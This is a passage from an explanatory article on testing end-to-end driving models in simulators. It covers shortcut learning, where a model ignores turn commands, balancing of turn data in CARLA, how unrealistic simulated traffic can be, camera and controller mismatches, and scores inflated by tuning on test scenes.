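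WA-JEPA learned a different shortcut. The model receives a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, but on HUGSIM and AlpaSim it often ignores the command and drives straight through junctions. In 78% of the turns in its training data, the car's past motion already revealed the turn, and the images usually revealed the other turns. When the researchers changed the command to "straight" on 300 recorded turns, the model still planned a turn in 279. Training on more recordings in which the command is redundant would do little to teach the model to use it. As with Pomerleau's ditch, it would be more useful to train on junctions where two rules that normally agree lead to different actions.

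Kieto tried to design such coverage from the start. CARLA's autopilot chooses its direction at random at intersections, so ordinary recordings contain an uncontrolled mix of turns. Kieto's program listed every starting point on the map, worked out which manoeuvres were possible at the next junction, and let the autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It kept the recording only if the car had performed a manoeuvre that was still needed.

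Although the recordings were balanced, 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, 6% left turns and 5% right turns, because even a drive with a turn consists mostly of straight road. The validation error on right turns stayed about twice as high as on straight road. This difference would be largely invisible in an average over all frames, yet Kieto expects most closed-loop failures to happen on turns. The experiment included no controlled comparison of balanced and unbalanced recordings, so it cannot show how much balancing improved the driving.

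### What the simulators leave out

In AlpaSim, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does. A car that waits correctly and then starts a little late may be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have braked in reality. Simulated traffic that reacts creates a different problem. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the human driver's path among reactive cars, 17.6% of scenes ended in a collision. HUGSIM inserts extra vehicles into most of its scenes and steers some of them to hit the car. The recorded human drive scores 0.88 without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them, so a model that copied the expert's path exactly would also score badly.

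The models are also tested with unfamiliar cameras and control software. Each model needs images from the cameras it was trained with, so where a simulator has different ones, the researchers construct the missing views from the images available. For UniAD, an older model, this left up to 62% of a rear view black on Odyssey. The controller, which turns a plan into steering, also affects the results. When *LaWanle* replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, its policy passed only six of 12 turns it had previously driven cleanly. Across five models, the success rate on turns averaged 64% in the simulator that each model's developers had used and 36% in the other two.

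Lao Siji never trained on the 433 test scenes, but Gao and colleagues used them during development to choose the training method, the speed rules and the version they submitted to a competition. Its score of 0.907 on those scenes may therefore overstate how well it drives in others. The submitted version came third on the competition's private test. It also matched the best models tested on HUGSIM, where its score rose from 0.182 as shipped to 0.460.

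These projects provide much less evidence from real roads. Openpilot's speed control was in use on public roads before the retraining, but Gao and colleagues report no road test of the retrained policy. Zhou and colleagues used real recordings but tested their planner in a simulator, and Kieto's car existed only in CARLA. ALVINN drove a real van, but without matching open-loop and closed-loop scores. None of these projects tested the same weights on recorded drives and then in a real car on the same streets, a comparison that would separate the model's errors from those the simulator adds.
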